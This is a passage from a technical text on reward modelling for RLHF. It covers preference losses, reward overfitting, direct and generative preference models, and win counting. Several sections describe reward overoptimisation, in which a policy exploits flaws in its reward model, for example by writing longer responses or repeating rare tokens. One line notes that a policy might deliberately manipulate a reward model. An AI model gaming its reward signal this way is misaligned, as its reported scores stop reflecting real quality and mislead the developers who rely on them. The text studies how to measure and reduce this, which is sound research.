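Multiplying the verdicts' probabilities assumes that the verdicts are independent given the scores. InstructGPT's data violated this assumption. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person's judgment on one occasion, and the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28.

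Pairs taken from one ranking contain less information than the same number of pairs from separate rankings. When the InstructGPT developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by putting all pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses, so a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than a prompt with six. Another solution is to model the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of nine responses as a series of choices, first the best of all nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to its strength. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

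A subtler dependence arises when earlier verdicts influence which pairs raters see next. For example, a developer may train the policy on the first batch and collect the second from the improved policy. Fang and colleagues note that the standard theory assumes the choice of pairs is independent of the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the choice of pairs also changes what the fit converges to, because the pairs that occur most often get the most weight.

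### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this matters less than it seems, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which they call order consistency. It doesn't have to predict preference probabilities. If the learned score is any increasing function of the true one, the same response scores highest under both.

They also prove that a model agreeing closely enough with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order. But the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. As calculated earlier, even a perfect predictor could match at most 84% of single verdicts from InstructGPT's raters, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary human data.

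The argument holds for best-of-$n$ selection but not fully for reinforcement learning, which also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. If three responses in a GRPO group score 1, 2 and 3, the middle score equals the mean, so training neither raises nor lowers that response's probability. If they score 1, 2 and 30, the order is the same, but the mean is 11 and training makes the middle response less probable.

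If a reward model only needs to rank responses in the right order, the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose splitting up the pairs and training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single prompt and response, whether that response won its comparison. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score, which estimates how likely the response is to beat a random opponent. This method works with any off-the-shelf classifier but discards some information, since a good response that lost to an excellent one is labeled only as a loser.

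They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and simulated raters with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model scored that pick. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better at higher error rates. Human labels probably fall in the classifier's range. If every pair has a right answer and raters err independently, two raters who agree 80% of the time are each wrong about 11% of the time.

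The simulated raters chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the true scores and $\beta$ sets the raters' accuracy. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled scores. The classifier therefore outperformed the Bradley-Terry loss on noisy data even though the Bradley-Terry assumptions held, so the cause must be how the networks learned from limited data. Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of the text, and the result may not hold when the whole language model is retrained as a reward model.

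## Reward overfitting and reward overoptimisation

Reward overfitting occurs when a reward model learns accidental patterns in the verdicts it was trained on and so predicts new verdicts less well. Reward overoptimisation occurs later, when a policy training against the finished reward model finds responses that score higher than they deserve, so the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

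A developer can detect overfitting with comparisons held back from training, but not overoptimisation, because those comparisons contain responses written before the policy changed. Detecting overoptimisation requires an independent evaluator to judge what the policy writes now. According to Lambert, an overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas overoptimisation happens because the score was never quite the right measure.

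### More than one pass through the data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's reward model tended to overfit after one epoch, or one pass through the comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) found much the same in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to relabel Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, then fitted models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters to the new labels. The loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes.

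*A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, trained reward models for five passes over the data and found that accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall much. Held-out loss can still rise, because it also depends on how confident the model is in its mistakes. If a model gives the wrong response a 60% chance of winning, the loss on that pair is 0.92. At 99%, the loss is 4.6, but both count as one mistake when measuring accuracy. Extra passes can therefore make a model overconfident without changing which response it scores higher. This matters little for best-of-$n$ selection but more for reinforcement learning, which uses the gaps between scores.

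Repeating old comparisons helps much less than collecting new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models on labels from a larger reward model. The held-out loss, which would be 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. The extra passes did no harm here, perhaps because the labels contained no noise to memorise.

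### How one wrong verdict can mislead the policy

Zhu and colleagues trace overfitting to responses that appear in very few comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Raters compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. The thousand comparisons put the estimated gap between responses 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1. Response 1 wins the single comparison with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and response 3 wins it with probability 0.27.

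If option 3 wins, that comparison adds $\log(1 + e^{-(r_3 - r_1)})$ to the loss, where $r_1$ and $r_3$ are the fitted scores. This term shrinks as $r_3$ rises but never reaches zero. Because option 3 never loses a comparison, nothing pulls its score back down, and maximum likelihood sends it to infinity. If option 1 wins, option 3's score goes to minus infinity. The reward model overfits in both cases, since it predicts 0% or 100% when the true probability is 73%, but only the wrong verdict leads the policy to the wrong response.

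Actual training stops before any score reaches infinity. Suppose it stops with scores of 1, 0 and 4, and that the starting policy $\pi_0$ writes option 3 only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$, so a smaller penalty coefficient $\beta$ lets it chase the scores harder:

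| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Share of option 1 | Share of option 3 | Average fitted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting policy) | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 58.9% | 5.3% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 56.4% | 22.9% | 1.48 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 87.8% | 3.62 | 0.11 |

The policy first shifts from option 2 to option 1, which is a real improvement. It then shifts to option 3 and the true score collapses, while the fitted score rises throughout. Overfitting alone causes the overoptimisation here.

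Most responses in a real dataset, like option 3, appear in only one comparison. The network scores features that responses share, so the risk comes from features that appear in only a few comparisons. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens because an artefact of reward model training made those tokens score well.

The example also explains why a short training run helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, then after one gradient step they are proportional to wins minus losses. With 731 wins for option 1 over option 2 and the one wrong verdict, wins minus losses come to 461 for option 1, 1 for option 3 and -462 for option 2. Option 1 is far ahead because one comparison can move a score only a little. But the scores are crude, because options 2 and 3 end up far apart even though they are equally good.

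### Softer labels, penalties and pessimism

Zhu and colleagues wanted to train for longer without the runaway scores. Their method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. After each pass, software moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

$$y_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-m)\,y_i + m\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,a_i) - r_\theta(x_i,b_i)\big)$$

The label $y_i$ starts at 1 if response $a_i$ beat $b_i$ and at 0 if it lost. The number $m$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the label toward the prediction. With $m = 0.7$, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6, the new label is $0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72$.

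When a pair has many comparisons, its predicted win rate settles near the observed one before the labels have moved far. When it has very few, the scores barely move in one pass, so the prediction stays near 50% and the label drifts to 50% too. The pair then stops changing the scores, and option 3 keeps roughly the score it started with.

In simulations with 10 and 20 options, the held-out loss kept falling under this smoothing method and the policy found the best option, while ordinary maximum likelihood overfitted. The held-out loss also kept falling with language models. When Zhu and colleagues then trained a small policy with PPO, its true reward declined after a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept growing under the smoothed one. They had used the ordinary model's checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, so early stopping did not prevent overoptimisation.

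These results call for caution, partly because the simulations used a single random seed. The proof that common pairs are scored correctly also assumes that labels have hardly moved by the end of training, but the language model experiments used $m = 0.7$, which moves a label most of the way after one pass. The same analysis shows that if the procedure ran forever, every label would end at one half and every score difference at zero. Training with smoothing can therefore run longer, but it still has to be stopped.

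A more familiar remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme scores to the loss. Suppose we add $\frac{\lambda}{2}(r_1^2 + r_2^2 + r_3^2)$ to the summed loss in the example with the wrong verdict. Any positive $\lambda$ keeps option 3's score finite. Option 1 again scores highest once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.5, and the gap between options 1 and 2 hardly changes, because the thousand comparisons between them outweigh the small penalty. So ordinary regularisation would also solve this case, if the developer knew how strong to make it. According to Lambert, most reward models are trained with the basic loss and no added regularisation.

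Pessimism subtracts a margin from each score after the reward model is fitted, with larger margins for responses that have fewer comparisons. A response then needs solid evidence to rank first, but good responses that raters seldom saw also lose points. Pessimism fails in the three-option example because an infinite score remains infinite after a finite margin is subtracted. The pessimistic version also overfitted and overoptimised in Zhu and colleagues' simulations. Its theoretical guarantee requires bounded scores and a best response that appears in a fixed share of the comparisons. The right margin is also hard to calculate for a neural network.

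### Length as a shortcut

Some faults in a reward model remain however much data it is trained on, so overoptimisation can occur without overfitting. If raters tend to choose longer responses, the reward model learns that length predicts winning. Held-out comparisons from the same raters show the same tendency, so relying on length may even improve held-out accuracy, and the usual test does not reveal the fault. But the tendency holds only for the lengths that raters saw, and a policy that earns reward for writing more will soon write responses outside that range.

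Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between response length and score in two Bradley-Terry reward models. They sampled several responses to each of 2,000 prompts and calculated the correlation within each prompt. It averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier open model, and 0.06 for their own model. They suggest that part of the difference comes from three datasets they added, in which the preferred responses are shorter than the rejected ones.

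Selecting the highest-scoring responses favours longer ones even when score and length are only weakly correlated. The correlation of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B means that length accounts for less than 4% of the variation in its scores. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the best of eight responses scores 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average. It is therefore expected to be 0.27 standard deviations longer than the mean with UltraRM-13B and 0.09 with the other model. The next round of training then starts from a policy that already writes longer responses.

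Dong and colleagues trained policies with both reward models, and once more with their own model after subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character. AlpacaEval 2, like Arena-Hard, uses a language model to compare responses, and its figure is corrected for length:

| Reward model | Response length (second row = 100) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 114 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
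| Dong and colleagues' model | 100 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| The same with a length penalty | 58 | 38.1 | 22.1 |

Even the model with a correlation of 0.06 produced a policy that wrote much longer responses than the starting model, which is why they tried the penalty. The penalty cut length by 42% and raised the length-controlled score, but it lowered the Arena-Hard score, which isn't corrected for length. Either the shorter responses lost something useful or the evaluator favours long ones. UltraRM-13B is also weaker at reasoning, so length doesn't fully explain its poor results.

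### A reward model in place of the raters

Tracking overoptimisation with human judges would require a large batch of new judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher score, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. With policies of 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, they either trained against a proxy using PPO or used the proxy for best-of-$n$ selection, and they scored the results with the gold model.

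One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers from ever larger samples:

| Best of | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | a remark about stirring liquid | 0.65 | -0.15 |
| 1,000 | a description of a tornado | 0.90 | -0.34 |
| 30,000 | a description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

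The proxy score can only rise as the sample grows, since there are more answers to choose from. The gold score varies erratically on a single question and becomes smooth only when averaged over many. In the last row, the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. This exposes a weakness of the design, which measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model but not how far that model departs from people's judgments.

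### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. They set the starting policy's score to zero. For best-of-$n$ selection and for reinforcement learning, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \gamma_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \gamma_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

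The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it later declines. (Gao and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma$.) Both depend on the reward model's size and data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

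With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve gives:

| $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen samples. The gain peaks at about $n = 1{,}400$, and sampling more after that makes the chosen response worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$.

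They explain the coefficients by separating two effects. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average gold score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\; s$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The policy improves less than the proxy score predicts, but it never gets worse. This kind of noise therefore lowers $\alpha$ but can't cause the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute $\gamma$ mainly to the policy moving outside the range of responses on which the proxy was trained, as with length.

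Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, so they were harder to exploit. More data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Weak evidence suggests that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of training data, which would make the loss a useful warning sign. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as the smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues caution that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for one that is.

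### What later studies confirm and correct

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the basic pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Prompted judges are vulnerable to it too. Researchers still use the experimental design. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label 278,496 pairs in the same all-or-nothing way.

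*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse, so length is evidently not the only shortcut.

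Lambert also describes an experiment that used human labels, which Gao and colleagues' design lacks. In Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, the researchers split their comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in that model's scores stopped carrying over to the other's.

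The main gap in the 2022 results was the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. They prove that no policy trained on $M$ comparisons and held within a KL divergence of $K$ can improve the average true score by more than

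$$\sigma_r \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ explains why gains first grow in proportion to $d$. The limit from $M$ says that past a certain divergence the comparisons have no more information to give. It also grows extremely slowly. With $q = 1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 10%.

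To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly (0.571). $\log M$ fitted nearly as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (0.990), and they could tell those two apart only with the larger proxies. The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and didn't train one, so the law is untested for PPO and GRPO. It is also untested for human raters.

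In the proof, the reward model gives each response its expected true score given all the comparisons. A policy's average reward then equals its expected true score, so training harder may stop helping but can't hurt on average. After a single win, such a model would raise option 3's score modestly instead of sending it to infinity. Overoptimisation therefore requires scores that are more extreme than the evidence supports. Penalties and smoothed labels correct this when there is little evidence. They don't help with length, where the comparisons strongly support the score, but only for responses like those that raters saw.

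### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the standard defence, and Lambert reports that most RLHF projects still use one in 2026. It limits how far a policy can drift, but sources disagree on whether it does more. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same benefit as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given divergence, but requires more training steps.

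With either method the developer has to know where to stop. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow with $\log(qM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify an extra 2.3 units of divergence. Nobody knows $q$ for a real task, so developers can use the rule to adjust a budget that already works but not to find the first one. A budget also doesn't transfer between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement, and a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with quality.

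The alternative is to track the score from a second evaluator and stop when it peaks. Splitting the dataset, as Anthropic did, provides a second evaluator without new labels, but leaves each reward model with only half the data. The second model will expose errors peculiar to one half, like the single wrong verdict in the three-option example, but won't expose a preference for length that runs through both.

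### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose disagreement measures uncertainty. To apply pessimism in practice, the developer can use the group's lowest score, or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents ensembles as a common way to build uncertainty into reward models.

How well ensembles work depends on how their members differ. If all members train on the same comparisons, they all train on the wrong verdict for option 3. If each trains on its own random resample of the data, about 37% of them never train on that comparison, and the members disagree about option 3, as they should. Resampling will not make them disagree about length. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 study whose title says that they "mitigate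 but do not eliminate reward hacking". Each extra member must also score every response during training.

### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and refit the reward model, so that it again scores responses like those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score rises by $\gamma_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. In units of $\gamma_{\text{RL}}\, d$, the second round adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same across rounds and that distances add up.

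*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a gold reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy, instead of continuing from the last one, was the most robust procedure, although it left the policy less room to improve. Restarting may have helped because it discards any exploits the policy learned from the previous reward model.

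New responses alone don't correct a fault in the reward model, which takes new verdicts from someone who doesn't share the fault. Dong and colleagues used one unchanged reward model to label new responses in all three of their rounds. Their policy scored 31.3 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5 for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, but they report that the repeated rounds amplified the bias towards length.

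## Direct preference models

A direct preference model takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that one response is preferred to the other, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately. The direct model therefore needs no assumption about how scores translate into preferences. But reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, and much recent work on direct preference models is about how to obtain it.

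### The training recipe

Dong and colleagues turn each comparison into a multiple-choice question. Each training example contains the prompt, then the two responses labelled A and B, then the letter of the response that the rater chose. The order of the responses is random because if the chosen response always came first, the model would learn to answer "A" whatever the responses were.

A language model then trains on these texts by next-token prediction, which is also how it learned to write. The loss is

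$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\phi(z_i \mid x_i, a_i, b_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt in comparison $i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the responses labelled A and B, $z_i$ is the correct letter, and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. This is maximum likelihood again, but the probability no longer has to come from a difference between two scores. To use the trained model, software reads the probabilities of the two letters, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and rescales them as it would for a prompted judge:

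$$\hat{P}(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

In the earlier example with three responses, the best Bradley-Terry fit matched none of the observed win rates. With enough comparisons, a direct preference model can match all three: 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 50% for A over C. But its predictions for A against B and B against C don't determine its prediction for A against C, so it may need more data to get that pair right.

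Dong and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a direct preference model from the same version of Llama 3 on the same comparisons. The direct preference model did about as well as the reward model on chat and safety, and clearly better on reasoning. This may be because it reads both responses together, but the models also differed in their output layers. The reward model had to learn a new one from scratch, while the direct preference model kept the original.

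They took the idea of using next-token prediction from earlier work, including SLiC-HF, a training method from 2023. Another forerunner is PairRM, which grew out of a system in *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) for picking the best of 11 language models' answers to the same request. A small network took the request and two answers as input and gave each answer a score that applied only to that pair. The difference between the two scores measured confidence in the choice. The training labels came from automatic measures of how closely each answer resembled a reference answer, not from raters. Dong and colleagues report that PairRM, with only 0.4 billion parameters, later labelled the training data for a policy that won 26.4% of comparisons on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

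### What joint reading adds

Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring each response separately works well when responses differ obviously, but that strong models produce responses nearly equal in quality. A difference of a few words between two short answers may make one much more helpful or harmful than the other.

Suppose two solutions to an equation agree for five lines, and then one drops a minus sign on the sixth. A reward model scores each solution separately, so the missing sign has to account for the entire difference between the scores. A direct preference model reads both solutions in one text. Its attention layers let each word draw on earlier words, so the model can compare the sixth line of the second solution with the sixth line of the first. It still has to work out which line is right, but the comparison shows where the solutions differ.

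Because a direct preference model reads both responses together, it also avoids the Bradley-Terry model's problem with near-copies. It can give a response with one corrected date a 95% chance of being preferred to the original and a chance close to 50% of being preferred to unrelated responses.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

The model may give inconsistent probabilities for the same pair when the order of the responses is swapped. Suppose it gives $a$ a 70% chance of winning when $a$ comes first, and gives $b$ a 45% chance when $b$ comes first. These should sum to 100%, but they sum to 115%. In most language models, a word can draw only on earlier words, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse.

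Shuffling the order of the two responses during training teaches the model that neither position wins more often overall, but its preference on a particular pair can still depend on the order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the output remains "highly asymmetric" even after shuffling.

The model may also fail to produce a consistent ranking. It can prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$, each with 70% probability. This cycle may correctly reflect raters' preferences, in which case no reward model could match it, or it may be a mistake. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

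### Making the two orders agree

One solution is to run the network in both orders and subtract:

$$\hat{P}(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(g(x,a,b) - g(x,b,a)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the number the network outputs for the two responses in the given order. Swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses the sign of the difference, and $\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d) = 1$ for any $d$, so the two probabilities sum to one. If $g$ is half the log-odds of the response in the first slot, the example above gives 63% for $a$ and 37% for $b$.

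This construction can still represent cycles. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) tested it on artificial preferences between numbers, not texts. The preferences combined a difference in scores with an interaction between the two items. When the interaction was strong enough to produce cycles, the construction stayed accurate, while a network that subtracted separate scores failed.

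Zhang and colleagues take a different approach in their General Preference Model. The network reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs a list of $2k$ numbers instead of one. Each pair of numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a plane, so a response has one point in each of $k$ planes. If $(u_l(a), w_l(a))$ is the point for response $a$ in plane $l$, the score for $a$ against $b$ is

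$$s(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big[u_l(a)\,w_l(b) - w_l(a)\,u_l(b)\big]$$

and the preference probability is $\sigma(s)$. The weights $\lambda_l(x) \ge 0$ depend only on the prompt, so one plane can count more for a poem and another for a medical question. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ reverses the sign of every bracket, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities for the two orders therefore sum to one without a second run.

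Cycles can arise even in a single plane. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses these scores to train policies, places every point at distance 1 from the origin. The bracket then equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $a$ to $b$. If A, B and C lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so with $\lambda = 1$, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\sigma(0.87) = 70\%$.

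If the points may lie at any distance from the origin, the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response $a$ sits at $(r(x,a), 1)$, and the bracket becomes $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that $k$ planes can represent any set of scores among $2k$ responses, so eight planes suffice for 16 responses. The proof does not show that a network can learn suitable points from data.

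The General Preference Model reduces each response separately to a few coordinates and then compares the coordinates, so it falls between a reward model and a direct preference model. It can represent cyclic preferences and needs only one run per response. But because it compares only the coordinates, it can't match the sixth line of one solution with the sixth line of another.

### Generative reward models

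A generative reward model is a language model trained to write its verdict as text. Dong and colleagues' model is a simple example whose verdict is a single letter. Other models write an analysis of the two responses before giving a verdict.

A generative reward model can have exactly the same prompt and output as a prompted judge but, unlike the judge, it has been trained on preference data for the task. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) took Llama 3.1 8B with a standard judging prompt and trained it on UltraFeedback. Before training, the model matched 52% of the labels on new pairs when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. After training, the version that answered at once matched 73% to 74%. Because a language model labelled UltraFeedback, the training taught Llama to imitate the labelling model's preferences rather than people's.

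In one of the test prompts, the user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A named two and response B named three. In its explanation, the untrained judge counted the longer list in B's favour. The trained model first criticised A for lacking detail, but then chose it, citing the user's request for two species.

A drawback of training is that it puts part of the standard in the model's parameters, so editing the written criteria may change the verdicts less than it would with a prompted judge.

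Preference datasets usually record which response won but not why, so developers need another source of reasoning to train on. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own reasoning. They trained on the analyses that ended in the recorded verdict, but accuracy stayed at 67%, possibly because a poor analysis still ends in the right verdict about half the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when they used DPO to make analyses with the right verdict more probable than analyses with the wrong one.

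Another approach is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for choosing the same response as the rater and 0 otherwise. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, object that this gives every pair the same weight, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss uses the factor $1 - \sigma(d)$ to give more weight to pairs the model gets wrong. They restore that factor in a model that reasons about one response at a time and is then asked whether the response is good. If the probability of "Yes", averaged over several samples of reasoning, is $p^+$ for one response and $p^-$ for the other, the first wins with probability $p^+/(p^+ + p^-)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $p$ as the strength. Their model is generative, but because it judges each response separately, it is a reward model and not a direct preference model.

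### The chance of beating a reference response

The simplest way to turn a comparison into a reward is to compare each new response with a fixed reference response and use the probability that the new response wins as the reward. The reference can be a human-written answer or the response the policy produces when it always picks the most likely next word.

Mahan and colleagues point out a link with ordinary reward models. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

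$$\log \frac{P(a \succ a_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{1 - P(a \succ a_{\text{ref}} \mid x)} = r(x,a) - r(x,a_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Using these log-odds as the reward would therefore train the policy exactly as the reward model's scores would. Using the probability itself would train it differently, because probabilities compress differences near 0 and 1. Increases from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% are equal in probability, but the second is more than six times as large in log-odds.

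If the model reasons before answering, its probability ends up close to 0 or 1, as with a prompted judge, and neither version works well. Log-odds would turn the probably meaningless difference between 99.9% and 99.99% into a large gap in reward. If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, changing the reference can also change the ranking of the responses.

### Counting wins

A developer can instead compare the responses in a GRPO group with one another and reward each one for its wins. For example, if response A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the four responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. GRPO then subtracts the mean of 1.5 from each count and divides by the standard deviation of 1.12.

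Now suppose C beats A and nothing else changes. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so these three form a cycle. Each also beats D, so all three have two wins, and the standard deviation falls to 0.87.

| Response | Wins without a cycle | GRPO's value | Wins with a cycle | GRPO's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 2 | +0.58 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 2 | +0.58 |
| C | 1 | -0.45 | 2 | +0.58 |
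| D | 0 | -1.34 | 0 | -1.73 |

With the cycle, training raises the probabilities of A, B and C by equal amounts and pushes D's probability down harder. This is reasonable if raters' preferences really are cyclic. But if one of the three verdicts was a mistake, the policy doesn't learn which response is best.

Win counting produces one number per response, so it can't preserve a cycle. It ranks responses by average win rate, as Bradley-Terry scores do when the data cover all pairs evenly. Its advantage over a reward model has to come from better comparisons of the responses being ranked. Methods that preserve cycles instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

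A win count also ignores how decisive each win was. When four responses are almost identical, the verdicts are nearly random, but if they happen to form a ranking, GRPO's values still range from +1.34 to -1.34. One alternative is to sum the model's confidence over all of a response's comparisons. Jiang and colleagues found that this picked the best answer more reliably than counting wins, although they were selecting answers, not training a policy.

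Best-of-$n$ selection requires only the winner, so software can keep a current winner and compare it with each remaining response in turn. This takes only $n-1$ comparisons, but the result is unreliable when the preferences form a cycle. With the cycle among A, B and C, whichever of the three is compared last wins.

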